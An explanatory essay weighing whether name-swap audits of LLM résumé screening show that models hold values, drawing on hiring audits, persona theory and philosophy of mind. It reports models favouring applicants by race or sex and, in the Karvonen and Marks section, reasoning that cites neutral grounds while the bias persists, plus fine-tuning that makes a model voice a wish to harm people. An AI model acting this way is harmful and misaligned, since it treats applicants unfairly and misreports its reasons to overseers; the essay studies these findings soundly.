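# Does demographic bias in language models reveal their values?

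## What is in dispute and what would count as a value

Companies now use large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, to help decide which job applicants to interview. Researchers who test the models often find demographic bias, meaning that a model treats people differently by race, sex or nationality when nothing else about them differs. They disagree about what the bias reveals. Some think a model that keeps favouring one group has something like a preference for that group. Others think the bias is a pattern that shows up in one kind of test and may be absent from another.

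Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several models real résumés and changed only the names, so that the same applicant seemed Black in one version and White in another, or female in one and male in another. The models had to answer yes or no to interviewing each applicant. With a bare prompt, interview rates were almost equal. When Karvonen and Marks added details that a real vacancy would have, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, the rates differed by as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. The dispute is over what, if anything, this difference reveals about the models' values.

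If a demographic gap in a model's hiring decisions is a habit local to hiring, an employer can patch it, perhaps by rewording the prompt or retraining the model on hiring decisions. The employer then has no particular reason to fear that the model will favour the same groups when it grades essays or ranks patients. If the gap expresses a value, the same preference would also shape decisions that nobody has tested, including ones where nobody would think to look for race or sex, and a patch for hiring would leave most of it in place.

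### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a very large collection of books, articles, code and online conversations through a neural network and adjust the network until it predicts well how each text continues. The result is called a base model. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, a base model wrote part of a story about Linda, who asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a network has to track what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, as well as get the grammar right. A base model can therefore write as many different characters, some fair-minded and some prejudiced.

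A base model does not yet behave as an assistant. Developers can make it act roughly like one by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and a helper; one early version put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Post-training turns the model into an assistant more thoroughly. Developers collect ratings of the model's answers, from people or other AI systems, and adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Some also write principles for the answers to follow. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, which answers with a fairly constant personality that is polite, well informed, and unwilling to help with crimes.

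That personality is the Assistant character, which is worth distinguishing from the model that writes it. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue layout, the model continued the request as though it were a line in a data file instead of writing a poem.

A demographic bias could enter during pretraining or post-training. The pretraining text contains a long record of discrimination, and post-training introduces developers' and raters' ideas about how to avoid it.

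### Three accounts of the bias

On the surface account, a demographic bias is a local habit, left by training or produced by the test, that predicts little about the model's other behaviour. This account often appears in work by researchers who describe it as the default view and then argue against it. For instance, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* describes it as common to view models as passive tools without goals or values of their own.

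Direct evidence also supports the surface account. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and then tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants affected the results about as much as the applicants' demographics did. This is roughly what we should expect if biases are mostly products of how they are measured.

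On the value account, a demographic bias expresses a stable preference that also shapes the model's other choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that a single numerical scale fitted the choices better as models grew larger. They concluded that biases that look haphazardly parroted can be evidence of an emerging value system. Their concern extends well beyond hiring, because the danger from a capable AI system depends on its inclinations as well as its abilities. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced models, based on social-survey questions put to 106 models. Surveys give the value account only limited support, since a model could answer a questionnaire consistently and still follow some other pattern when it sorts résumés. For the account to hold, the preference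 behind the hiring gap must also affect the model's decisions about loans, triage and everything else.

According to the character account, the bias is evidence about the kind of character the model is playing. Marks and colleagues supply the theory behind this account, though they say many others had the basic idea before them. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a piece of training, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" For example, training on insecure code can make a model express a wish to harm people. Their explanation is that someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's programs is probably not decent in other ways.

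In the résumé case, if post-training has made the Assistant resemble a recruiter who gives under-represented applicants the benefit of the doubt, it should also show other attitudes common among such recruiters, along with the hiring gap. The character account therefore predicts more spillover than the surface account does, specifically into traits that go together in the people and fictional characters of the pretraining text.

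The character account overlaps a good deal with the value account, since a character can have values, but the two differ on what should happen when the model is asked to write as somebody else. If the bias belongs to the character, it should change to suit the new speaker, whereas a preference that belongs to the model itself should persist.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the underlying model has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it has no aims and runs the character much as an operating system runs a program. They also allow that post-training may make small additions outside any character, such as a filter that removes sexual content. A hiring gap could come from such an addition, one that slightly shifts certain answers and is unconnected to the personality users meet. The surface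 account would then be right about the gap, even if the character account were right about nearly everything else.

### Where a disposition comes from and how deep it goes

Demographic bias does come from training, as people often object to the value account, but that doesn't settle whether it reveals a model's values. Everything a model does comes from training, including its arithmetic and its French, and people also get their values from somewhere, including their families, their schools and the culture of their time. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a philosophical defence of AI cognition, use the "Just an X" sceptic to illustrate a gap in method in the philosophy of AI. Mazeika and colleagues already describe values as something models acquire during training.

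A woman who grew up in a village that distrusted outsiders might have acquired both her accent and her own distrust of outsiders there. The accent affects how she pronounces a few vowels, and a voice coach could probably change it, while the distrust affects whom she hires, where she travels and how she votes. One has to judge which trait is more fundamental to her by how much of her life each affects, not by the history of the village.

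We can know what caused a bias without knowing how deep it is. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared fourteen models and found that the only one from 2023 favoured White-sounding names, while the later ones favoured Black-sounding names or showed no clear gap. They suggest that changes in post-training caused the difference. Even if they are right, the bias need not be shallow. The gap could have reversed because developers added a superficial corrective rule, ended up with a different Assistant character, or shifted a preference that affects all the model's choices.

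Post-training can produce preferences that affect a model's behavior outside the setting in which they were trained. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decided whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be given a dice problem (heads) or asked for a script for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). They cut the message off just before the result and had the model complete it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across fifty versions of the test, it gave higher probability to whichever side led to the task it preferred. Its base model typically gave the two sides about even odds.

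This preference therefore came from post-training, and it still appeared in text written in the user's voice, which is far from what post-training normally covers. The tasks were extreme and unrelated to race or sex, so the result does not transfer to hiring. But it does rule out the general argument that whatever post-training adds must be superficial.

The origin of a bias is still useful evidence because it shows developers where to intervene and can rule out some explanations. For example, if a base model already has a bias, the Assistant character cannot be its only source.

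### Three senses of "value"

Part of the disagreement is about what "value" means. In the weakest sense, a value is a regularity in behaviour, such as a model answering yes more often for one kind of name than for another under certain conditions. The gap that Karvonen and Marks measured is a value in this sense more or less by definition. But a vending machine's tendency to reject worn coins would also count as a value, so neither side should be satisfied with this definition.

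A stronger sense requires a compact scale that predicts choices in new situations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, show what a serious test of this kind looks like, although they test for beliefs and not for preferences. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. Each case came with sixteen differently worded prompts. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stood behind all sixteen answers as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no prompt j, their formula is

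logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

where logit(p) means the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α_j and β_j are constants fitted for that prompt. They require β_j to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely.

That restriction is important because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, one number can encode any behaviour if there is no limit on how it maps onto answers. With the limit in place, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions put the held-back answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, and they remained accurate for framings and subject areas not used in the fitting. The predictions were less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions shifted when the same choice was presented as a bet.

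A corresponding test for demographic bias would be to estimate from hiring decisions how strongly a model favours a group, then check whether that estimate predicts its decisions about loans or patients. The success with beliefs suggests that capable models are coherent enough for such a test to make sense. It doesn't show what the result would be, because a model may have coherent beliefs about kidney disease but no coherent preferences about race.

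In the most demanding sense, a value is an internal state that causes a model's choices and that the model treats as a reason. A state that pushes the answer toward yes whenever a certain name appears is a cause. It becomes a reason when it enters the model's deliberation, so that the model cites it, weighs it against other considerations or defends it under challenge. A human recruiter who favours a kind of name without noticing, and would be embarrassed to find out, might have the same decision statistics as one who thinks they ought to favour it and can explain why.

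Which of these senses is enough for a real preference depends on one's philosophy of mind. Dispositionalists hold that to want something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which wanting an outcome means being inclined toward actions that would probably produce it if one's beliefs were correct. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes good sense of its behaviour as rational.

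Neither view requires any particular internal mechanism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism does not require consciousness either. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On their definition, as Smolin and Wilder quote it, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

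A thermometer's behaviour is easy to predict by assuming that it wants to display the right temperature, but it would be odd to credit it with a desire. Dennett's reply, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report it, is that attributing beliefs and desires to a system has to explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. They illustrate this with a program whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town. The program met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like, and little besides that goal connects those conversations.

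The same standard applies to the hiring gap. One explanation is that the model prefers Black applicants. A narrower one is that certain names raise the chance of a yes in prompts like the one tested. If the gap appears only in such prompts, the narrower explanation is enough, and a preference explains nothing more. If similar gaps appear across many unrelated tasks, the narrower explanation turns into a long list of separate effects, and attributing a preference begins to be justified. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise treat it as crucial whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to explain them, and they reach only a tentative conclusion.

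Other philosophers think that having a belief or desire takes more than behaviour. Representationalists, probably the majority in the philosophy of mind, hold that it also requires suitable representations inside the system. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to conscious experience as part of believing, so a system without experience could be a borderline case of believing at best. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

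Researchers also disagree about whose preference it would be. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues on interpretationist grounds that the characters have minds, whereas *Fictionalism about Personas* treats them as fictional characters that the model generates. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, locates what we talk to in the single conversation and its memory. In a relevant experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times. About half of the variation in the models' probabilities depended on which line of reasoning preceded them.

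Most of the evidence on demographic bias can be assessed without settling these disputes. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-desires" for desires attributed to a system from its behaviour, leaving open whether they are genuine. If a model is only playing a recruiter with settled prejudices, its behaviour is still predictable, and an applicant it rejects has the same complaint as if the prejudices were genuine.

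### Five questions to ask of the evidence

These are the tests that separate the three accounts:

1. Does the bias survive changes of wording and context?
2. Does it extend to other tasks?
3. How does it change with training?
4. What carries it inside the model?
5. Does it survive reasoning?

Rewording the prompt is the easiest check, and only the surface account predicts that the bias will disappear. But a bias that disappears could still reflect a value, since people also act on their real values in some settings and suppress them in others. Karvonen and Marks saw almost no gap until they added the realistic details. A bias that comes and goes at random with trivial rephrasing counts against the value account, but one that changes systematically with the situation may not.

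Extension to other tasks is the most informative of the five because the accounts' predictions differ most there. The surface account predicts that bias will vary from task to task with no consistent pattern. The value account predicts that the same groups will be favored by comparable amounts wherever the model has to choose between people. On the character account, an outlook spreads across tasks, so a bias in hiring should be accompanied by opinions and manners that have no direct connection to hiring.

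Training provides evidence about a bias's origin and depth. Comparing a base model with the instruction-tuned model made from it shows at which stage the bias arose. To test depth, researchers train a model on something narrow and look at what else changes. If a little retraining on résumés removes the hiring gap but leaves every other bias unchanged, the gap was probably a separate habit.

Researchers search for the source of a bias in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. They can look for a pattern that marks race or sex and alter it to see whether the model's decisions change, a technique known as steering. If they do, the pattern is a cause of those decisions, but it may represent a preference or only the information that a name sounds female, which a model also needs for harmless tasks such as choosing pronouns.

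Many models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this can help show whether they treat the bias as a reason for their decisions. A bias that disappears when they reason first looks like a snap response. If it persists and the model openly argues for it, that is about the strongest evidence of a value, in the demanding sense, that behaviour alone can provide. Karvonen and Marks found that the gap persisted, but the written reasoning justified the decisions on neutral grounds without mentioning race or sex. This could be a preference that the model leaves out of its reasoning or an influence on the answer that the reasoning never picked up, and the text alone does not show which.

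## Hiring audits that change only the candidate's name

Economists sent fictitious job applications to employers for decades before anyone asked a language model to read a résumé. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Some had distinctively White names, such as Emily or Greg, and others had distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Résumés with White names received 50 percent more callbacks, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). But employers rarely called anyone, so the callback gap (the difference between the two groups' rates of reaching the next hiring stage) was only about 3.2 percentage points.

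In a much larger experiment, described in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American companies. The contact rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for applicants with White names than for those with Black names. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* gives the base rate as 25.1 percent, so a Black name reduced an applicant's chance of being contacted by about 8 percent.

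The averages in that experiment don't show how much companies differed. Twenty-three firms accounted for nearly 40 percent of the racial gap. Men and women did about equally well overall, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, so some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

Language models suit this method better than employers do. An employer who receives the same résumé twice under two names will notice, so economists have to vary the applications and send large numbers of them. A model keeps no memory between separate requests, so researchers can show it an application, record the answer, and then show it the identical application under another name.

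### Fourteen models and one-word answers

Gao and colleagues copied the Kline experiment as closely as they could, with models in place of employers. They took about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies and built four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same schooling, job history, age and sex, and differed only in their first and last names. They gave the model the firm's name, the job title, the location and the date, followed by one candidate's profile, and asked it to answer as a hiring manager with only "yes" or "no". They set the models' randomness to zero and switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, so they were measuring answers given without deliberation.

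Most pairs reveal nothing, because the model gives both candidates the same answer. The information is in the discordant pairs, where one candidate gets a yes and the other a no. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the audit from 2023, had 1,396 of these. In 953 the White-named candidate got the yes, and in 443 the Black-named one did. The callback gap follows directly:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

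McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce such a split. If the race that a name suggests made no difference, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin, and 1,396 tosses should give about 698 each way, with a standard deviation of about 19. Writing b and c for the two counts, the test computes

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Any test statistic above 3.84 would be significant at the 5 percent level, so chance is not a serious explanation for the gap. The four pairs built on the same vacancy are not independent, but when Gao and colleagues allowed for this, the interval around the gap was still only 1.82 to 2.43 points.

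Their results for all fourteen models follow, in percentage points. A plus sign means the model favoured White names or men, and a minus sign means it favoured Black names or women.

| Model | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
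| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |

The racial gaps for GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-oss-120b, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku are too small to distinguish from zero. Those for Gemini and Grok are not significant after correcting for the number of models. The other seven newer models clearly favoured Black names. For the comparison by sex, each model judged 48,048 pairs. Ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini showed no gap.

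The same percentage-point gap is a larger relative difference in rejection rates when a screener is lenient than when it is strict. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91 percent of candidates, so its 2-point racial gap means it rejected roughly 10 percent of the Black-named candidates and 8 percent of the White-named ones. The rejection rate was therefore about a quarter higher for Black-named candidates.

A model can have a gap near zero and still change its answer often when the name changes. GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the changes went almost equally in both directions (1,382 and 1,421). Individual names, or plain instability, changed many of its decisions without producing a racial lean. Its rate of yes answers was also 13 percent in the race test and 45 percent in the sex test, under the same prompt. Gao and colleagues don't explain this difference,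 which is far larger than any gap they report.

### How much the reversal can bear

The reversal between the 2023 model and the later ones is clearest in OpenAI's models, where the racial gap went from +2.12 in GPT-3.5-turbo to −0.61 in GPT-4o-mini and about zero in GPT-5.4-mini. Gao and colleagues suggest that the earliest post-training didn't remove a pro-White pattern learned from the pretraining text, that later post-training overcorrected, and that developers have since moved towards neutrality.

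The early part of this story rests on one 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, so we can't tell whether models of that year generally favoured White names or whether this one was unusual. The later part is also doubtful, because GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. GPT-5.4-mini, however, shows that a recent model can come out even on both race and sex, at least when it answers in one word. Successive products also differ in much besides their post-training, so only matched base and instruction-tuned models can show whether post-training is responsible.

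Gao and colleagues also say that the race and sex gaps are positively correlated across models, and they read this as a sign of a common mechanism that shifts models towards minority and female candidates together. This matters for the value account, because we would expect such a correlation if one general attitude lay behind both gaps. But they give no coefficient. The thirteen pairs of figures in the table above have a correlation of about 0.31, which is weak for so few models, and without GPT-3.5-turbo it falls to −0.07. Among the newer models, then, how far a model favours Black names does not predict how far it favours women. Claude 3 Haiku has the largest sex gap of all and no clear racial gap, while Llama-3.1-8B has the largest racial gap and a modest sex gap.

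### Other audits of the same models

*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used résumés and recorded interviews from 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. When GPT-3.5 rated the original applications, women and minorities more often got the top score, but they might have been better candidates. To remove that possible explanation, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They replaced names, pronouns and titles, and assigned the college at random from three similar Texas universities. The models wrote a short summary of each candidate's strengths and weaknesses, then gave a hiring score from 1 to 5.

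Most of the models rated women somewhat above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates somewhat above White ones. In their supplementary analysis of eleven models, Gaebler and colleagues convert these differences into hiring rates. The resulting gaps are a few percentage points, and they are largest when only the top-scoring candidates would be hired.

They then tried to make the pattern go away, using GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt four times by translating it into another language and back, dropped the written summary, took out the interviews, and told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. They also moved the job from their diverse Texas district to a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils. The pattern survived every change with only modest variation. This counts against the simplest version of the surface account,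 because a pattern produced by one peculiar prompt would not have survived. However, all of the changes stayed within one task, so they give little evidence about whether the lean would extend beyond rating teachers.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale of 0 to 100. They drew each applicant's experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions and assigned names at random. They did not pair the résumés, so they relied on the large sample to make the groups equally qualified. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

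These differences are tiny on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer hired everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35 percent of applicants would be hired. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to be hired than White men with similar résumés, and Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely.

The study shows that an overall racial gap can hide opposite effects for men and women. A Black name lowered a man's score by 0.30 and raised a woman's by about 0.16 (the difference between 0.38 and 0.22). These effects nearly cancel, so the overall racial gap that An and colleagues report is only −0.07. Neither "favours Black applicants" nor "disfavours Black applicants" describes this model. If the model has a preference, it concerns particular combinations of race and sex. An and colleagues later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude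 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower.

All three audits tested GPT-3.5, and each got a different result. It favoured White people and men when Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, and minorities and women when Gaebler and colleagues gave it whole applications. When An and colleagues asked for a score, it favoured women of both races and put Black men last. Some of the variation may come from differences between versions, since OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version, one that found extensive racial and gender bias and one that found neither.

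The reversal between model generations depends on GPT-3.5 alone, and that model's bias has no stable direction. This weakens both the case for a reversal and any claim that GPT-3.5 had a settled racial preference. The evidence on newer models is more consistent, especially on gender, where repeated audits find that the models favor women in hiring decisions. The audits agree much less on race. Most of the newer models that An and colleagues tested rated Black men lower, while Gaebler and colleagues found a slight preference for Black candidates in an overlapping set of models.

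### Choosing between two candidates

The audits so far showed the model one candidate at a time. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked each model to pick the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. The test covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each.

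A model that judged only the contents of the CVs would pick the same CV both times, and so choose one man and one woman. Across more than 30,000 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, so in every 100 pairs, the woman won both rounds in about 14 more pairs than the man did. All 22 models favored women, including several that reason before answering. When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's sex, the share of women chosen rose to 58.9 percent. The preference disappeared when he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and used each label equally often for the man's CV and the woman's, so the names were clearly causing it.

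In the same data, the models picked whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5 percent of the time. This lean was twice as strong as the lean towards women, but it can't explain it, since men and women came first equally often. Twenty-one of the 22 models significantly favoured the first candidate. Since hardly anyone would say that the models value people for being listed first, a consistent tendency is weak evidence of a value.

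Rozado also had the models score each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women scored negligibly higher (by 0.09 standard deviations), and no single model showed a significant difference. The lean may work as a tie-breaker, since the paired CVs were closely matched and the model had to pick one, whereas on a ten-point scale it could give both an 8. Or seeing a man and a woman side by side may make sex more noticeable. Either way, a model may show a clear lean when it ranks a shortlist and almost none when it screens applicants one by one. This is compatible with the value account, since people's weak preferences also show mostly when other things are equal. But such a weak preference would have limited effect, because it would seldom outweigh a real difference in qualifications.

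### Audits that point the other way

Some studies find the older pattern, in which White people or men come out ahead. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) has the most striking figures. White names led in 85.1 percent of its statistical tests and Black names in 8.6 percent, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. These percentages are shares of tests, not callback gaps, and a test can count towards the 85.1 percent even if the difference within it is small.

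The models in Wilson and Caliskan's study also did a different job. They were embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the lists for each résumé and a job description, and treated the closest résumés as the ones a recruiter would see. The models were not asked to judge anyone and did not answer as assistants. A name changes the similarity because it is part of the text. The name's frequency in the training text and the length of the document also affect the similarity. A name that often occurs in writing about professional work could bring a résumé closer to a job description without the model making anything like a judgement about the applicant. The result matters to employers who use such search tools, but it is weak evidence about a chatbot's values in either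 direction.

The results in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) are harder to dismiss, because the researchers used ordinary chat models and still found that they favored men. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés for each of six racial and ethnic groups and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by between 1 and 3 percent. One of the five, GPT-4o-mini, had advanced women to the next stage more often than men, by 1.85 points, in the audit by Gao and colleagues. Here, in the role of a regular recruiter, it estimated men's salaries $899 higher than women's.

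Part of the explanation is that Keita and colleagues changed more than names. They also varied the wording to match how people often describe applicants, so a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". To separate the two kinds of cue, they took 300 of the résumés and put male names, titles and pronouns with the female wording, and female ones with the male wording. The wording affected the estimates of all four models in this follow-up. The name, title and pronouns on their own raised the estimates for men in three of the four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, and in one when it described a senior expert with fairness training. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

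So some of the male advantage comes from the name line, perhaps because of the question the models had to answer. Estimating a salary partly means predicting what employers pay, and employers pay women less than comparable men. A model could predict that accurately and still recommend the woman for the job. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked models for advice about named people in situations such as buying a car and predicting an election. Many of the questions in *What's in a Name?* also require predicting how others will treat someone. The advice was least favourable for names associated with Black women, the group that GPT-3.5 scored highest when An and colleagues asked about hiring. If the same model favours women when it decides and men when it predicts, it has no general tendency to favour one sex, and any value behind its answers would have to be more specific,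 such as a view about whom it ought to help.

Most of these designs compare two named candidates, so a gap in scores could be a bonus for one or a penalty for the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds a third résumé with no name on it. One Gemini model scored a weak résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name, and one Claude model scored two strong résumés higher with a name from any of the three groups. In those cases the model was reacting to the presence of a name as well as, or instead of, the group that the name suggested.

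### From the effect of a name to a reason for it

A well-run audit changes only the name on an application, so it establishes that the name caused any difference in the decision. But a name suggests education, income and citizenship as well as race. Gaebler and colleagues checked whether particular names had large effects beyond that of the group they signalled, and found only small ones. That makes it less likely that a few names produced their result, but it can't separate race from whatever else the names used for each group have in common.

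An audit that finds no bias may also have missed it. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the real applications and had the model rate them again. The differences between groups hardly changed, and a simple statistical program could still predict most applicants' race and sex from what was left. A model might therefore pass a name test and still treat groups differently because of other clues. It might also pass because the prompt was too bare. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested passed until the vacancy looked realistic.

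Even when the effect is real, the audit leaves open why the name matters to the model. Economists who study employers have long had this problem, and they distinguish two explanations. One is taste, where an employer simply likes or dislikes dealing with a group and would accept a worse worker to indulge it. The other is statistical discrimination. Here the employer cares only about ability but can't observe it fully, and uses the group as a clue. In the standard model, an employer's estimate of an applicant's ability is

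estimate = λ · s + (1 − λ) · m

where s is the ability that the résumé suggests, m is the average that the employer believes the applicant's group to have, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how reliable the résumé is. Suppose that the résumé suggests 80, that the employer believes the group averages to be 64 and 60, and that λ is 0.75. Two people with identical résumés then get estimates of 76 and 75. The employer has no preference between the groups and still ranks one above the other every time.

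A language model could do the same, since its training text contains many true and false claims about groups, and a résumé leaves much out. The lean towards Black names in newer models doesn't rule this out, because a screener might suppose that someone who reached the same grades and jobs despite discrimination is probably more capable than the résumé shows. That would be a belief about ability, perhaps a mistaken one, and it would call for a different remedy than a preference would.

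Under the formula, the gap between the two estimates should shrink as the application becomes more informative, which a pure preference would not predict. The gap is (1 − λ) times the difference in group averages, so raising λ to 0.95 in the example reduces it from 1 point to 0.2. Gaebler and colleagues came close to testing this when they removed the interviews and gave GPT-3.5 only the résumé. If the model had been using names to fill gaps in its knowledge, the differences should have grown noticeably, but they stayed about the same. This is some evidence against statistical discrimination, though it comes from one old model, and the interviews may have added little to the résumés.

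In Rozado's results, the models chose women more often in professions that employ more women, with a correlation of 0.48 across the 70 professions. That looks like a stereotype about who suits which job. But the models also chose women more often than men in every profession, including those where men predominate, which a stereotype about occupations cannot explain. Most likely, the models have a general lean towards women and make a smaller adjustment for the kind of job.

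The model may also be predicting what decision the employer would want, a possibility with no close counterpart among human employers. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women more, and penalised Black men less, when applicants were in California and New York than when they were in Florida, Georgia and Texas. A model imitating a typical local recruiter would adjust to local politics in this way. A model with a fixed preference would have no reason to, and nor would one estimating ability, unless its estimates of ability differed by state. With only five states, this evidence is no more than a hint.

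## How the bias changes with context, and what models say about it

Most audits keep the prompt fixed and change the applicant's name. Karvonen and Marks also changed the prompt in their test of interview decisions, which used 111 résumés from information technology workers. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. The simple version contained little besides that instruction and the résumé. In the realistic version, they added the name of a real company, such as Meta or General Motors, text about its culture from its careers page, and sometimes the job's location.

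With the simple prompt, the racial gap was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models, which anyone can download. Adding details about Meta to the prompt raised the gap from 2 points to 11 in one of them, Mistral Small 24B. Three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o) had gaps of 6 to 9 points with the Meta details when they answered only yes or no. These figures are averages over four anti-bias instructions, and the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company and instruction. The gaps between men and women followed the same pattern but were generally smaller. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

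Part of the increase has a simple explanation. The open models accepted 86 to 95 percent of candidates with the simple prompt and 40 to 83 percent with the realistic one. A model that says yes to almost everyone has few decisions left for a name to change. To see how much this matters, suppose that a favoured name raises the logit of the acceptance rate p by a small fixed amount δ. The acceptance rate then rises by about

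p · (1 − p) · δ

Mistral's acceptance rate, p, fell from 86.9 to 39.7 percent with the realistic prompt, so p(1 − p) rose from 0.114 to 0.239. If a name's effect on the log-odds of acceptance had stayed the same, the gap would have roughly doubled. It grew more than fivefold, which suggests that the realistic prompt more than doubled that effect. This estimate is rough, and the starting gap was so small that sampling error could change the ratio a good deal.

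Asking models for reasons had inconsistent effects. When the commercial models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the gap at Meta disappeared. It came back when Karvonen and Marks added a rule to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent, so the reasoning had not corrected whatever produced the gap. (Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under that rule, and they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.) *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised résumés with subtle social and cultural clues, reports that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias, though the effect differed from model to model.

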